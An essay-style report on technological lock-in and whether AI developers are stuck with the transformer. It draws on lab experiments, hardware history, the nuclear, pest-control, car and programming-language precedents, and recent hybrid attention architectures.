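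Heggedal and Helland (2014) repeated the experiment with the original software, and the design details here come from their paper, *Platform Selection in the Lab*. Each market had four players, split evenly between two types. A player earned more when players of the other type used the same platform and less when the other player of the same type did, much as sellers want many buyers and few competitors. Everyone had to use one platform for the first five periods and could choose for the next ten. In one version, each player earned 9 points per period if all four used the better platform and 7 if all four used the worse one.

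With these payoffs, Heggedal and Helland got the same result as Hossain and Morgan. Then they changed one number. A player who was on the worse platform with both players of the other type, and without the competitor, now received 24 points before fees instead of 13. After this change, the better platform's share fell below 30% in the last ten periods. In theory the change should have made little difference, because it did not change a player's best response to any given choices by the others. An initial monopoly for the worse platform also made players less likely to choose the better one later, by about 11 percentage points with the new payoffs.

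Heggedal and Helland note that even these failures were not lock-in, because the players kept changing their minds and never settled on the worse platform.

Using the experiment against Arthur has a more basic problem. Bozzo (2009), an economics blogger who read the original paper, objected that the experiment left out both features that produce lock-in in Arthur's model: payoffs that grow with the total number of past adoptions, and players who arrive in random order. One platform was also best for everybody. The result is good evidence that a head start alone does not trap people who can reconsider every few minutes at little cost, but we can infer little from it about an industry that has spent a decade improving one design.

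A later experiment, reported in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin, 2016), came closer to real switching decisions by making choices irreversible and giving each player private information about how much switching was worth. Players switched readily once others had, but they were more reluctant to switch first than the theory predicted. An AI company considering an unfamiliar design is in a similar position, and it also risks falling behind its competitors if the design performs worse than expected.

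### Neural networks were once the alternative

The hardest thing to replace in AI may be the equipment. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is the best idea. The paper's main example is deep learning.

Researchers had the first of the necessary algorithms in 1963 and most of them by 1989, but the field took decades to accept deep networks as promising. Hooker attributes this delay to the computers available at the time. Training a neural network mostly means multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Ordinary processors handle a long series of varied instructions well, but they were far too slow at this repetitive arithmetic. In the 2000s, researchers found that graphics chips, developed for video games and films, could do many of the multiplications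 at once. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most mainstream AI research tried to write knowledge down as explicit rules. Software also favoured this older approach, because LISP and Prolog, the field's preferred languages until the mid-1990s, suited rules much better than neural networks.

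This history is evidence for both sides of the lock-in argument. Hardware and software kept neural networks, a very promising design, out of use for decades. But neural networks eventually became the dominant design, and much of the work people had done on them in the meantime was ready when suitable chips arrived. Those chips were available by luck, because gamers had paid for their development. A safer design that required unusual hardware could not count on a similar accident.

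Hooker argues that such accidents matter more now that companies make chips specifically for neural networks. Developing a new chip took two to three years and, by a 2019 estimate, cost $30–80 million. This made commercial sense only if people would use the chip for more than three years. Chip designers therefore concentrate on operations that are sure to remain in demand, above all matrix multiplication.

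The specialised chips held back the capsule network, for example, an image-recognition design meant to better capture how the parts of an object fit together. Hooker reports that its unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but extremely slowly on the specialised chips. The chips can run almost any neural network, but they run some deep learning designs, including this one, so slowly that nobody would train a large version.

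The two to three years are probably a bigger obstacle today than the money, since even several times $80 million would be a small sum for the largest AI companies. Another obstacle is that nobody will start on the chip until the design looks promising, which is difficult to show without the chip.

### Software, skills and tests

*Should attention be all we need?* (2022) attributes the difficulty of switching in machine learning largely to shared software. Skills also make switching harder. Engineers who have spent years learning to keep large transformers stable during training are somewhat like the typists of the 1890s, because a new architecture would make part of their knowledge useless. They could still use the rest, such as how to prepare data and run thousands of chips together.

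The 2022 judgement may be too pessimistic about software, because AI systems can now do much of the rewriting. They may help less with the engineers' unwritten knowledge, at least for a design nobody has trained at scale.

Benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare systems, can also favour the established design. A new architecture that has had a few months of tuning will usually score worse than one that has had years, even if the new one would eventually do better. This is the same problem as in Arthur's second example, where B starts at 4 and A at 10. A safer design is at a further disadvantage if the benchmark does not measure safety, because the scores then leave out its main advantage.

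### Has AI research narrowed?

If these forces are strong, we would expect the range of ideas that researchers work on to shrink. *A narrowing of AI research?* looked for this in papers on arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post their work. It estimated what each paper was about with a topic model, a program that identifies subjects from the words that tend to occur together. It then calculated how the diversity of subjects changed over time.

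They found that diversity had stagnated in recent years. This is weaker evidence of narrowing than the title might suggest, because a field can stop becoming more diverse without narrowing. The differences between companies and universities were clearer. Research involving companies covered a smaller range of subjects and had more influence, as measured by citations and collaborations. Companies concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computation, and did relatively less work on other methods, on ethics and on uses such as health care.

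The study's final version dates from January 2022, so its figures don't describe the field today. It also measured the subjects of papers, not the designs of products. Researchers could study many subjects using only transformers, or try many architectures on a single problem. Its results are therefore only indirect evidence for the first premise of the lock-in argument, that developers converge, and they apply only to deep learning as a whole.

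The paper is more useful for explaining why researchers might neglect alternatives they consider valuable. It cites a 2011 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers can either improve the dominant technology or develop an alternative. Society would benefit from having the alternative in case circumstances change, but whoever works on it gets only a small part of that benefit, so nearly everyone works on the dominant technology. In another model, by Bryan and Lemus, competing firms rush towards the discoveries that pay off soonest and neglect research that would be worth more in the long run.

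If these models apply to AI, we can infer little about the quality of alternative designs from the shortage of research on them, and charities and governments may be the only funders with a reason to pay for such research.

### What the money has bought

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI.

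Money that a company has already spent can keep an old technology in use, but usually only for a while. Liebowitz and Margolis give the standard rule that a firm keeps its existing equipment as long as running it costs less than buying and running something new. Suppose a developer's present design costs 6 per unit of output to run on chips it already owns, while a new design would cost 4 to run plus 3 for different chips. The developer keeps the old design, because 6 is less than 7. When the old chips wear out and replacing them would also cost 3, the old design costs 9 and the new one still costs 7, so the developer switches.

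Lock-in can outlast the equipment if the pieces wear out at different times. Puffert explains the survival of railway gauges this way. A railway almost never replaces all its track and all its trains at once, so any new track or trains have to fit what is already there. AI companies have a similar problem when they buy new chips every year and want their software to run on all of them.

But a data centre constrains the choice of AI design much less than a railway track constrains the choice of train. The table gives a rough judgement of how much a developer could keep if it changed its design at one level.

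| Investment | New training recipe | New neural network in place of the transformer | System without neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, buildings and electricity | All | All | All, if the system needs large-scale computing |
| Chips for matrix multiplication | All | Most, if the network relies on large matrix multiplications | Little |
| General software such as PyTorch | Nearly all | Most | Little |
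| Code tuned for the transformer | Nearly all | Little | None |
| Weights of trained models | Often a good deal | Little | Little or none |
| Customers' software that sends and receives text | All | All, if the new system is as capable | All, if the new system is as capable |

Most of the $3 trillion pays for items in the first two rows, which a developer could keep after replacing the transformer with another network that runs well on the same chips. Tuned code and trained weights depend most on the transformer, but developers already replace much of both with each new generation of models. Capital investment is therefore strong evidence of lock-in to large-scale matrix arithmetic but weak evidence of lock-in to the transformer.

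This would change if companies bought large numbers of chips with the transformer's attention mechanism built into the circuits. Such chips could be faster and cheaper to run, but a developer that had filled its data centres with them would have to replace them to use a different architecture. By Hooker's three-year rule, a company would take that risk only if it already expected the transformer to last.

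The chips may also have influenced which architecture won in the first place. When a transformer trains on a text, it processes all the words at once, while the recurrent networks it replaced processed them one after another. The transformer therefore made much better use of chips that do many multiplications at the same time. A safer architecture would need the same property, or an advantage large enough to make up for lacking it.

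### AI developers look further ahead than Arthur's adopters

In Arthur's model, each adopter chooses once and ignores the effect on later adopters. A large AI developer makes the same choice for each new generation of models, so it benefits from its own earlier experience and has a reason to invest in a design that performs poorly at first. A developer with a long enough future would avoid the lock-in Arthur describes.

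The later a developer switches to a better technology, the longer it takes to make up the loss from switching. If one developer makes all the choices in Arthur's second example, then after 90 rounds with technology A, the next round returns 19, and later rounds return more. If the developer switches to B at that point, the first round returns only 4. B's returns rise faster, but for the next 75 rounds they stay below what A would have returned, and the developer needs about 150 rounds from the switch to make up the loss. A developer that expects decisive systems soon, or whose competitors all still use A, has little reason to switch.

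In the published version of the model, Arthur found that expecting others to choose A can strengthen the tendency to lock in. Chip and software suppliers who expect transformers to last will keep improving their products for transformers, which helps make that expectation come true.

Outside research can shorten the period in which a developer that switches is worse off. If other people had already given B the equivalent of 50 rounds of improvement, B would be worth 19 from the start, and the developer could switch without loss. University research probably teaches people less than commercial use does, but even if it were only half as effective, 50 rounds of it would halve the initial gap, from 15 to 7.5. For this reason, Arthur suggested that a central authority could pay people to explore promising technologies that the market neglects.

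## Have safer technologies lost to entrenched ones, and did research on them still pay off?

Funding research on neglected technologies makes sense only if someone eventually uses the results. In nuclear power, pest control, cars and programming, one design became standard while people worked on an alternative that seemed safer or cleaner. In all four cases, people eventually used some of that work, usually decades later. Historians still disagree about whether the losing designs were better, and lock-in explains only part of the delay.

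### Nuclear reactors

Most nuclear power plants are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Their main danger is that radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the reaction stops. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011.

Gas-cooled reactors at first seemed more likely to dominate than light-water reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The magazine cites Robin Cowan's 1990 study *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in*, which traces light water's dominance largely to the US Navy. The Navy wanted compact reactors for submarines and paid for much of light water's early development, so light water was years ahead when utilities began ordering power stations. American manufacturers then sold several early plants at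 a loss, and the US government subsidised light-water plants in Europe.

Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make their gas-cooled graphite reactors the world standard, but the last sale was to Spain in 1967. By the end of 1975, light-water reactors completely dominated the world market, and Canada's heavy-water design was the only potential competitor, according to a history by Bupp and Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*.

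Among the alternatives, the pebble-bed reactor, invented by the German scientist Rudolf Schulten, has the best claim to be safer. Its fuel consists of graphite balls six centimetres across, each holding thousands of uranium particles with heat-resistant coatings, and helium carries the heat away. In the 1980s, German engineers proposed a small "modular" version in which decay heat would escape by itself before the fuel got hot enough to fail. To shed heat this way, the reactor has to be bulky. A cubic metre of its core produces about one-thirtieth as much power as in a pressurised-water reactor, the most common light-water type, according to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*.

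The gas-cooled plants that Britain and France were selling in the 1960s had no such guarantee against overheating, so light water did not beat a demonstrably safer reactor. The modular design came later, when light water was already entrenched, and nobody built it. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* attributes this to path dependence, arguing that commitment to light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. But the pebble-bed reactor also had its own problems. Germany ran a small experimental one, the AVR, from 1966 to 1988, but closed its larger successor in 1989 after the equivalent of only 423 days at full power. The reasons were technical, economic and safety-related, according to *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, an article by the German nuclear safety organisation GRS.

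China took up the German modular concept. Tsinghua University started a small test reactor in 2000, and a demonstration plant called the HTR-PM began commercial operation in December 2023, after about eleven years of construction. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report safety tests on the plant's two reactors in August and September 2023. While each reactor was producing 200 megawatts of heat, the operators switched off the power supply, which stopped the helium blowers and water pumps. Both reactors cooled down without emergency cooling.

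The control rods went in during these tests, so the tests show that the plant can shed its decay heat, but not that it can stop the reaction unaided. Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA, tested both abilities together on a smaller gas-cooled reactor with a different core. It stopped the helium circulation at full power and kept the control rods out. The core briefly got hotter, and the higher temperature then slowed the reaction.

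Dong (2025), in *Featured article on Nature Communications*, calls the Chinese result the first confirmation that commercial-scale inherently safe reactors exist. GRS objects to the term "inherently safe". It accepts that the design rules out a core meltdown, but says that air or water leaking into the core could corrode the graphite, and that water could also speed up the reaction. The plant also lacks the pressure-tight containment building of a typical light-water reactor and relies mainly on the fuel's coatings to hold in radioactive material. A loss-of-cooling test can't establish how likely these other accidents are, so it can't show whether the plant is safer overall.

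Electricity from the HTR-PM still costs about 20% more than electricity from China's commercial pressurised-water plants. The HTR-PM's first commercial successor, a 660-megawatt gas-cooled reactor at Xuwei, will sell heat instead. Builders poured its first concrete in November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Construction of Chinese HTGR begins* (2026). Two pressurised-water reactors on the same site will produce steam, and the gas-cooled reactor will heat it further for a petrochemical complex, because light-water reactors do not get hot enough to do this themselves. The alternative design has therefore found a market alongside the dominant one, which still wins nearly all the orders for electricity. All eight reactors that China approved in July 2026 use pressurised water, according to World Nuclear News' *China approves construction of eight more reactors* (2026).

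Meanwhile, makers of light-water reactors have adopted cooling without pumps. Global Times' *Phase III of Haiyang Nuclear Power Complex starts construction* (2026) describes two new Chinese units as "passive" pressurised-water reactors. In such designs, gravity and natural circulation cool the core in an emergency. The American firm Westinghouse began work on a reactor of this type in the mid-1980s, and the first plants in this line started up in China in 2018. Even a safety improvement to the dominant design took more than thirty years to reach customers, so part of the pebble-bed reactor's delay is due to the slow pace of change in nuclear power generally, not to lock-in.

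### Pest control

Farmers took up synthetic pesticides quickly after 1945, and UC Riverside's *Integration of Various Pest Control Methods* describes most entomologists of the time as unreservedly optimistic about them. The main alternative is integrated pest management, in which farmers rely on natural predators, crop rotation and resistant plant varieties, and spray only when the expected damage justifies it. Kogan (1998), in *Integrated Pest Management*, traces its history to the late 1800s, well before synthetic pesticides. In 1959, entomologists at the University of California published a modern version, which they called integrated control.

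*Sprayed to Death* (Cowan and Gunby, 1996) uses the theory of competing technologies to explain why spraying remained dominant despite many claims that it was inferior.

One reason is that spraying makes the alternative less effective. Many insecticides kill the predators that would otherwise eat the pests, so a farmer who stops spraying may at first have many pests and few predators. Suppose spraying earns a farmer 100 a season, while integrated pest management earns 60 for the first two seasons and 110 after the predators recover. A farmer who switches loses 80 over the first two seasons and then gains 10 a season, so breaking even takes ten seasons. A tenant with a five-year lease would keep spraying. If the neighbours still spray, the predators may never recover.

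Pesticides, unlike the technologies in Arthur's model, can become less effective with use because pests evolve resistance, and farmers may respond by spraying more. The US National Research Council's *Ecologically Based Pest Management* (1996) lists resistance and pest outbreaks caused by pesticides among the problems of depending on them. A design can therefore stay dominant while it gets worse, if the alternatives get worse too. AI may have a mild version of this problem if researchers abandon an unfashionable design and nobody is left who knows how to make it work.

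The incentives are also similar to those in AI safety. *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management* points out that individual farmers do not pay for the harm their chemicals do to others. Chemical companies promote their sprays heavily, but integrated pest management is largely knowledge that anyone can use, so it has few commercial sponsors and needs public support.

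Indonesia did escape its dependence on insecticides, at least for rice. The chemicals had killed the spiders and other predators of the brown planthopper, an insect that then destroyed large areas of the crop. In 1986 the government banned 57 insecticides from rice fields, began to withdraw its pesticide subsidies and adopted integrated pest management as national policy. Research on the planthopper's predators gave the government a replacement for spraying. The change required both a crisis and a government willing to act on the research, and most other countries continued to rely on chemicals.

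Judging whether the losing technology was better is harder here than for reactors, because integrated pest management includes some spraying. High-yield farming may need some insecticide, and the best mix of spraying and other methods varies by crop, so the dispute is mostly about how much farmers should spray.

### Electric cars

In 1900, American factories made 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 cars with internal combustion engines. Four years later they made 21,692 cars, and all but about 300 had internal combustion engines. These figures come from Foreman-Peck's *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, which disputes the popular theory that, with a little more luck, steam or electric cars could have prevailed for a century.

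Foreman-Peck's best evidence is that American manufacturers had largely abandoned steam by 1904, four years before Ford's Model T brought large-scale production in 1908. Petrol cars therefore beat steam before they had the advantage of scale. If increasing returns had been strong, steam's early growth should also have attracted still more companies. Instead, the number of American companies starting to make steam cars rose from 8 in 1898 to 34 in 1901, then fell to 6 in 1904.

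Electric cars of the late 1890s needed recharging about every 16 miles, and their heavy batteries lasted two years at most. According to British estimates from 1900, an electric two-seater cost about 80% more to run than a small petrol car, even though the electric figure left out depreciation. Electric cars were clean and quiet, and sold in some American cities until the First World War, but few buyers would have chosen one for a long journey.

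Foreman-Peck also offers a statistical argument. If steam had a 50% chance of winning in each of four countries, and the countries developed their cars independently, it would have lost in all four only about 6% of the time. This argument is less convincing because the countries did not develop their cars independently. By 1904, American companies were copying European engines, so one early success in France could have influenced all four markets.

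The evidence that petrol cars deserved to win in 1904 is fairly strong, but it doesn't explain why electric cars took so long to return. By then, petrol stations, repair shops and factories all served petrol cars. Electric carmakers had been too slow to build a comparable network. When their trade association published a standard charging plug in February 1914, they had already lost nearly all their market (Rhodes 2014, *Car Wars*).

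The adoption of petrol cars resembles Liebowitz and Margolis's second-degree path dependence, since buyers in 1904 had no reason to worry about the climate. By the time carbon emissions became a reason to switch, the industry had spent decades improving petrol cars.

Regulation reopened the competition between electric and gasoline cars before electric cars were ready. In 1990, California ordered large carmakers to start selling zero-emission vehicles by 1998, then relaxed the rule in 1996. *Materials research super batteries and the technopolitics of electric automobility* (Eisler, 2017) describes the carmakers' coordinated resistance as well documented, and cites the historian David Kirsch's theory that one of their tactics was to invoke an imaginary "super battery". *Public policy industrial innovation and the zero emission vehicle* (Eisler, 2021), however, recounts that General Motors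 and Toyota both wanted a real battery that the company Ovonic had developed for consumer electronics, but adapting it to cars proved difficult.

The battery that finally succeeded in electric cars was also first sold in consumer electronics. Stanley Whittingham, a chemist at the oil company Exxon, published work on a rechargeable lithium battery in 1976, when high oil prices had revived interest in electric cars. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991, first for camcorders. Sales of phones and laptops then funded years of improvement, much as video game sales funded the chips that neural networks needed. Nissan's Leaf, one of the first mass-market cars to use lithium-ion batteries, went on sale in 2010. People bought more than 17 million electric cars (including plug-in hybrids) in 2024, over a fifth of all new cars sold, according to the International Energy Agency.

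The useful research on electric cars was therefore mostly on one component, the battery. Later electric cars used hardly anything from those of 1900, but battery research was valuable long before anyone could put the results in a family car. Safety researchers might benefit from looking for such components, since other industries can pay to improve them while the main design is out of favour.

### Programming languages

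The C programming language dates from the early 1970s, and its descendant C++ from the 1980s. Both let programmers control a computer's memory directly, which makes programs fast but allows dangerous mistakes. A program can write past the end of the space reserved for some data, or keep using memory after giving it up. Attackers can often exploit such errors to take over the machine. This has been publicly known since at least 1988, when the Morris worm used one to spread across the early internet.

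Safer languages already existed. Java, released in 1995, prevents most of these errors by managing memory automatically, but this slows programs down and takes away some of the control that an operating system needs. In 2002, researchers at AT&T and Cornell University published Cyclone, a safer dialect of C that kept much more of that control. It never attracted many users, and its developers stopped working on it a few years later. By then a vast amount of software was written in C and C++, and programmers had to modify their code to get Cyclone's protection.

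Rust adopted one of Cyclone's central ideas, grouping memory into "regions" so that a compiler can check when a program may use it. Rust's documentation lists Cyclone as a source for its approach to memory. The Rust compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of data and rejects code that might use the data after it has been freed. Graydon Hoare began Rust as a personal project in 2006, the browser maker Mozilla later supported it, and the first stable version came out in 2015. Google added support for Rust to the Android operating system in 2021.

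According to the Android Open Source Project, memory errors had been the largest source of Android security flaws since the first release and accounted for over 60% of the severe ones. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that, in Google's latest figures, they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time.

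Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on a single bug, which Google fixed before release, in about five million lines. Five more bugs would raise the rate to 1.2 per million lines, still about 800 times lower than the C and C++ rate. A more serious concern is that the comparison may be biased, because people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code. Differences in what the code does may also matter. But the bias would have to be extreme to explain a gap this large.

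Rust is not perfectly safe. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler can't check. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers found memory errors in Rust's standard libraries. Some of these could cause problems even in programs with no unsafe code of their own.

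Google avoided most of the work of switching by keeping its old code. Its developers write new parts of Android in Rust, which work alongside the existing C++. In the first three quarters of 2025, Google's own Android code had slightly more net growth in Rust than in C++. Google did not need to rewrite all of the old code, because it became safer as developers found and fixed its flaws. AI is making rewriting easier, though, and Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using it to convert one C library.

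Rust, the safer language, also turned out to be more productive. Android's developers spend about 25% less time reviewing changes in Rust than changes in C++, and have to undo medium and large changes about a quarter as often. This is the reverse of an alignment tax, and it makes Rust an imperfect precedent for AI, because Google's developers had good commercial reasons to adopt it besides security. A safer AI design that was slower or less capable would be harder to get adopted.

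### Why famous cases exaggerate lock-in

People who write about lock-in choose industries where a design became entrenched. Industries that replace a dangerous design within a few years get less attention, because historians have little to argue about and readers soon forget the old design.

Suppose that safer designs appeared in 100 industries, and that 80 of them switched quickly while 20 stayed with the older design. If historians wrote about 15 of the industries that got stuck and only 4 of the others, 79% of the well-known cases would show lock-in, although the true rate would be 20%. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones. Finding them would require a list of industries chosen without knowing which ones had switched.

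Few people cite refrigerators in debates about lock-in, even though the industry replaced its standard chemicals twice. Early household refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people if they leaked. Manufacturers adopted the much less toxic Freon during the 1930s, within about a decade of its invention. Freon turned out to damage the ozone layer, and the industry switched again after the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Rich countries had ended nearly all production of Freon and similar chemicals by 1996.

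Another bias makes research on alternatives look better than it is. People still discuss pebble-bed fuel, lithium batteries and Cyclone's regions because somebody eventually used them. Many other alternatives must have disappeared without anybody using them, and those are even easier to forget than the smooth replacements. The four cases show that research on a losing design can pay off decades later, but we can't use them to estimate how often.

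Foreman-Peck argues that people are more likely to attribute a big role to chance when they lack a plausible theory of why one technology won. Cheap American petrol favoured the steam car's simple engine, which burned a lot of it, but someone who doesn't know this may see the early success of steam cars as an accident. Later historians could make the same mistake about the transformer if they overlook how well it suited the available chips.

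### How long the research waited

The table shows the delay between an early published or working version of each alternative and its first important use. All the starting dates are debatable because each project built on older ideas.

| Research | Early version | First important use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pebble-bed reactor | Germany's AVR, 1966 | HTR-PM in commercial operation, 2023 | 57 years |
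| Integrated pest management | Integrated control, 1959 | Indonesia's national rice policy, 1986 | 27 years |
| Lithium batteries for cars | Whittingham's work, 1976 | Nissan Leaf, 2010 | 34 years |
| Region-based memory safety in a C-like language | Cyclone, 2002 | Rust in Android, 2021 | 19 years |

Delays this long would leave little hope for research on alternative AI designs if powerful AI is close. In the earlier example, a result that needs 19 years has only about a 2% chance of being ready in time if decisive systems arrive in five years on average, and a 39% chance if they arrive in 20 years on average.

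But much of the delay had little to do with lock-in. Researchers spent years turning early ideas into something people could use, and expensive batteries also delayed electric cars. The pebble-bed design that China built dates from the 1980s, not 1966, so its delay was about 40 years, including eleven years of construction.

For a finished alternative, the better measure is the time from a usable product to its adoption. Rust reached Android six years after its first stable version, and new Rust code overtook new C++ code there about four years later. Even if decisive systems took only five years on average to arrive, a six-year wait would have a 30% chance of ending before they did. AI is probably more like Rust than like reactors in this respect, because developers replace their models every year or so and can reuse most of their equipment. But Google could introduce Rust one component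 at a time, and an AI design that has to replace the whole model at once would probably take longer.

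## Have AI paradigms kept shifting?

AI companies replace their models every year or so, and each replacement is a chance to change the design. They have kept the same learning method since the early 2010s but have changed the form of their products several times.

### The record at each level

Deep learning took over computer vision first. In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and over the next few years deep networks displaced older methods in speech recognition and translation. Scott Alexander's evolutionary tree puts the start of this shift in 2010. No other learning method has since produced a leading general-purpose model.

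A few people still try to build AI without neural networks. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a 2026 program with no neural network. It tries to solve the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test by searching for short programs that reproduce the examples. People can read all of its reasoning, and each puzzle costs about $0.000035. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, which would have put it among the top entries in the 2025 contest but is far below what leading language models now score. Case and Danger don't want the field to give up neural networks, and they got their best contest result, 31.53%, by combining AlexNot with one.

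In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, a new architecture, for machine translation. Within about two years, most language research used it instead of recurrent networks, which carry forward a running summary of the text as they read. Researchers then proposed many more efficient variants of the transformer, but Gwern, a writer who catalogued them, concluded in mid-2023 that none had displaced the standard version outside a few niches.

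Training methods have changed more often. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had little training beyond pretraining. In 2022 OpenAI added reinforcement learning from human feedback, which it used to train ChatGPT. In September 2024 it released o1, a reasoning model trained with further reinforcement learning, and other developers released their own reasoning models within months.

Meanwhile, the product changed from a programming interface that continued whatever text a customer supplied to a chatbot at the end of 2022, and then to agents, which companies began selling widely in 2025. By February 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka was calling agentic coding the year's main theme in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026).

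### Transformers with less attention

The transformer has also changed a good deal since 2023, which is easy to miss because the name has stayed the same.

In an attention layer, each token (usually a word or part of a word) produces a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens and blends their values according to how well the keys match the query. Classic multi-head attention does this many times in parallel, with separate keys and values for each "head". Long texts need a lot of computation and memory, because doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons and the model has to store the keys and values of every earlier token.

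Raschka keeps a gallery of language model architectures, mostly from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It had 138 entries on 2 December 2026. The table gives some of the counts from Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*.

| Mechanism | Entries |
|---|---|
| Classic multi-head attention | 4 |
| Grouped-query attention and close relatives, in which heads share keys and values | 96 |
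| Latent attention, which stores keys and values in compressed form | 36 |
| Some layers that look only at nearby words | 46 |
| Some layers in the style of linear attention | 23 |
| Recurrent blocks of the Mamba or mLSTM kind | 9 |
| No self-attention at all | 1 |

Some models appear in more than one row. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, counts under both latent and linear attention. xLSTM 7B, the only model without self-attention, is also among the nine with recurrent blocks.

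Most of these mechanisms save resources but still work by comparing words with one another. The linear-attention and recurrent layers are a bigger change because they instead read the text in order and keep a memory of fixed size, much as the networks before the transformer did. In one common version, Gated DeltaNet, the layer uses its memory to make a prediction for each new word, then corrects the memory by part of the error. One learned setting controls how fast old contents fade, and another controls how strongly the new word changes them. Mamba layers serve the same purpose but update their memory differently. The mLSTM is a modern descendant of the LSTM, the best-known of the recurrent networks that transformers replaced.

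Gated DeltaNet layers use much less memory than ordinary attention layers on long texts. According to the formulas in Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs*, an attention head that uses lists of 128 numbers stores 2 × 128 numbers for every word, while a Gated DeltaNet head of the same size stores 128 × 128 numbers however long the text is. The two heads store the same amount at 64 words. At 262,144 words, roughly the longest text Qwen3-Next was built to handle, the attention head stores 4,096 times as much.

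But a memory of fixed size has to discard details, so nearly all these models are hybrids that keep some attention layers to look up exact words. Qwen3-Next has 36 Gated DeltaNet layers and 12 attention layers. The ratio is seven to one in Ling 2.5, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano has only 6 attention layers out of 52. Developers report big speed gains, with Ling 2.5 producing 3.5 times the output of a similarly sized model. Raschka cautions that such comparisons cover whole systems, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from the hybrid layers.

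Developers moved to hybrids unevenly. Versions of linear attention from 2020 onwards made models less accurate, and Raschka had never seen one in a leading open-weight model until 2025. That June, the Chinese company MiniMax released M1, which used linear attention. The company returned to ordinary attention for M2, saying that linear attention had done badly at reasoning and long conversations. In October Moonshot released a hybrid called Kimi Linear, and it later used the same approach in its flagship, K3. In February 2026 the Qwen team at Alibaba also moved its main line of models to a hybrid design.

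MiniMax's reversal is good evidence that switching costs are low for this part of the architecture, because a company that had spent heavily to adopt linear attention would probably not have dropped it by its next main model. Hybrids also resemble Google's use of Rust in Android, because developers can replace most of the attention layers and keep the rest. They still have to train a new model, but they would have done that anyway.

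Of the 138 entries, 32 (23%) have linear-attention-style or recurrent layers. This share doesn't measure adoption across the industry, because the gallery counts closely related models separately. Six of the 23 entries with linear-attention-style layers are versions of Qwen, and 6 of the 9 with Mamba or mLSTM blocks are versions of Nemotron. The gallery also leaves out the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about the architecture of their best systems, so outsiders can't tell whether those companies use such layers more than open-weight developers do or have stayed with ordinary attention.

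### A wager on the transformer

Jonathan Frankle has bet Sasha Rush, a fellow AI researcher, that on 1 January 2027 "a Transformer-like model will continue to hold the state-of-the-art ..." on most of the tasks researchers use to compare language systems. The wording comes from Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market on the bet. In April 2026 the market gave Frankle a 64% chance of winning.

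Forecasters on a similar Metaculus question were more confident. They put the chance that transformers will lead on most language benchmarks that day at 72% in October 2024, 90% in February 2025 and 98% in November 2025, although only 19 people had made a forecast by then. The wording does not explain the gap, since "transformer-like" should, if anything, be easier to satisfy than "transformer".

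Frankle will very probably win. But the word "like" matters a great deal, because it is not obvious what to call a network in which three out of four layers have no ordinary attention. Raschka regards Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear as transformers with some recurrent parts, and Nvidia's earlier Nemotron Nano 2 as a recurrent model with some transformer parts, though he admits they could all go in the same category. If hybrids count, Frankle could win even if developers had replaced most of the transformer's distinctive layers, so the result will be weak evidence of lock-in.

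One trader on Manifold gave up a bet against the transformer because they expected researchers to mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. The gallery suggests that researchers have worked on both.

### The best-funded bets against language models

Some well-known researchers think the industry needs a much bigger change. Yann LeCun left Meta after 12 years to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Bloomberg, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). At a conference in July, LeCun argued that language models handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). AMI is instead building world models, which he defines as models that let an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (quoted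 in ABC News, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026). LeCun has described this as the third revolution in AI, after deep learning and chatbots (quoted in *From language models to world models*, by the French data protection authority, CNIL).

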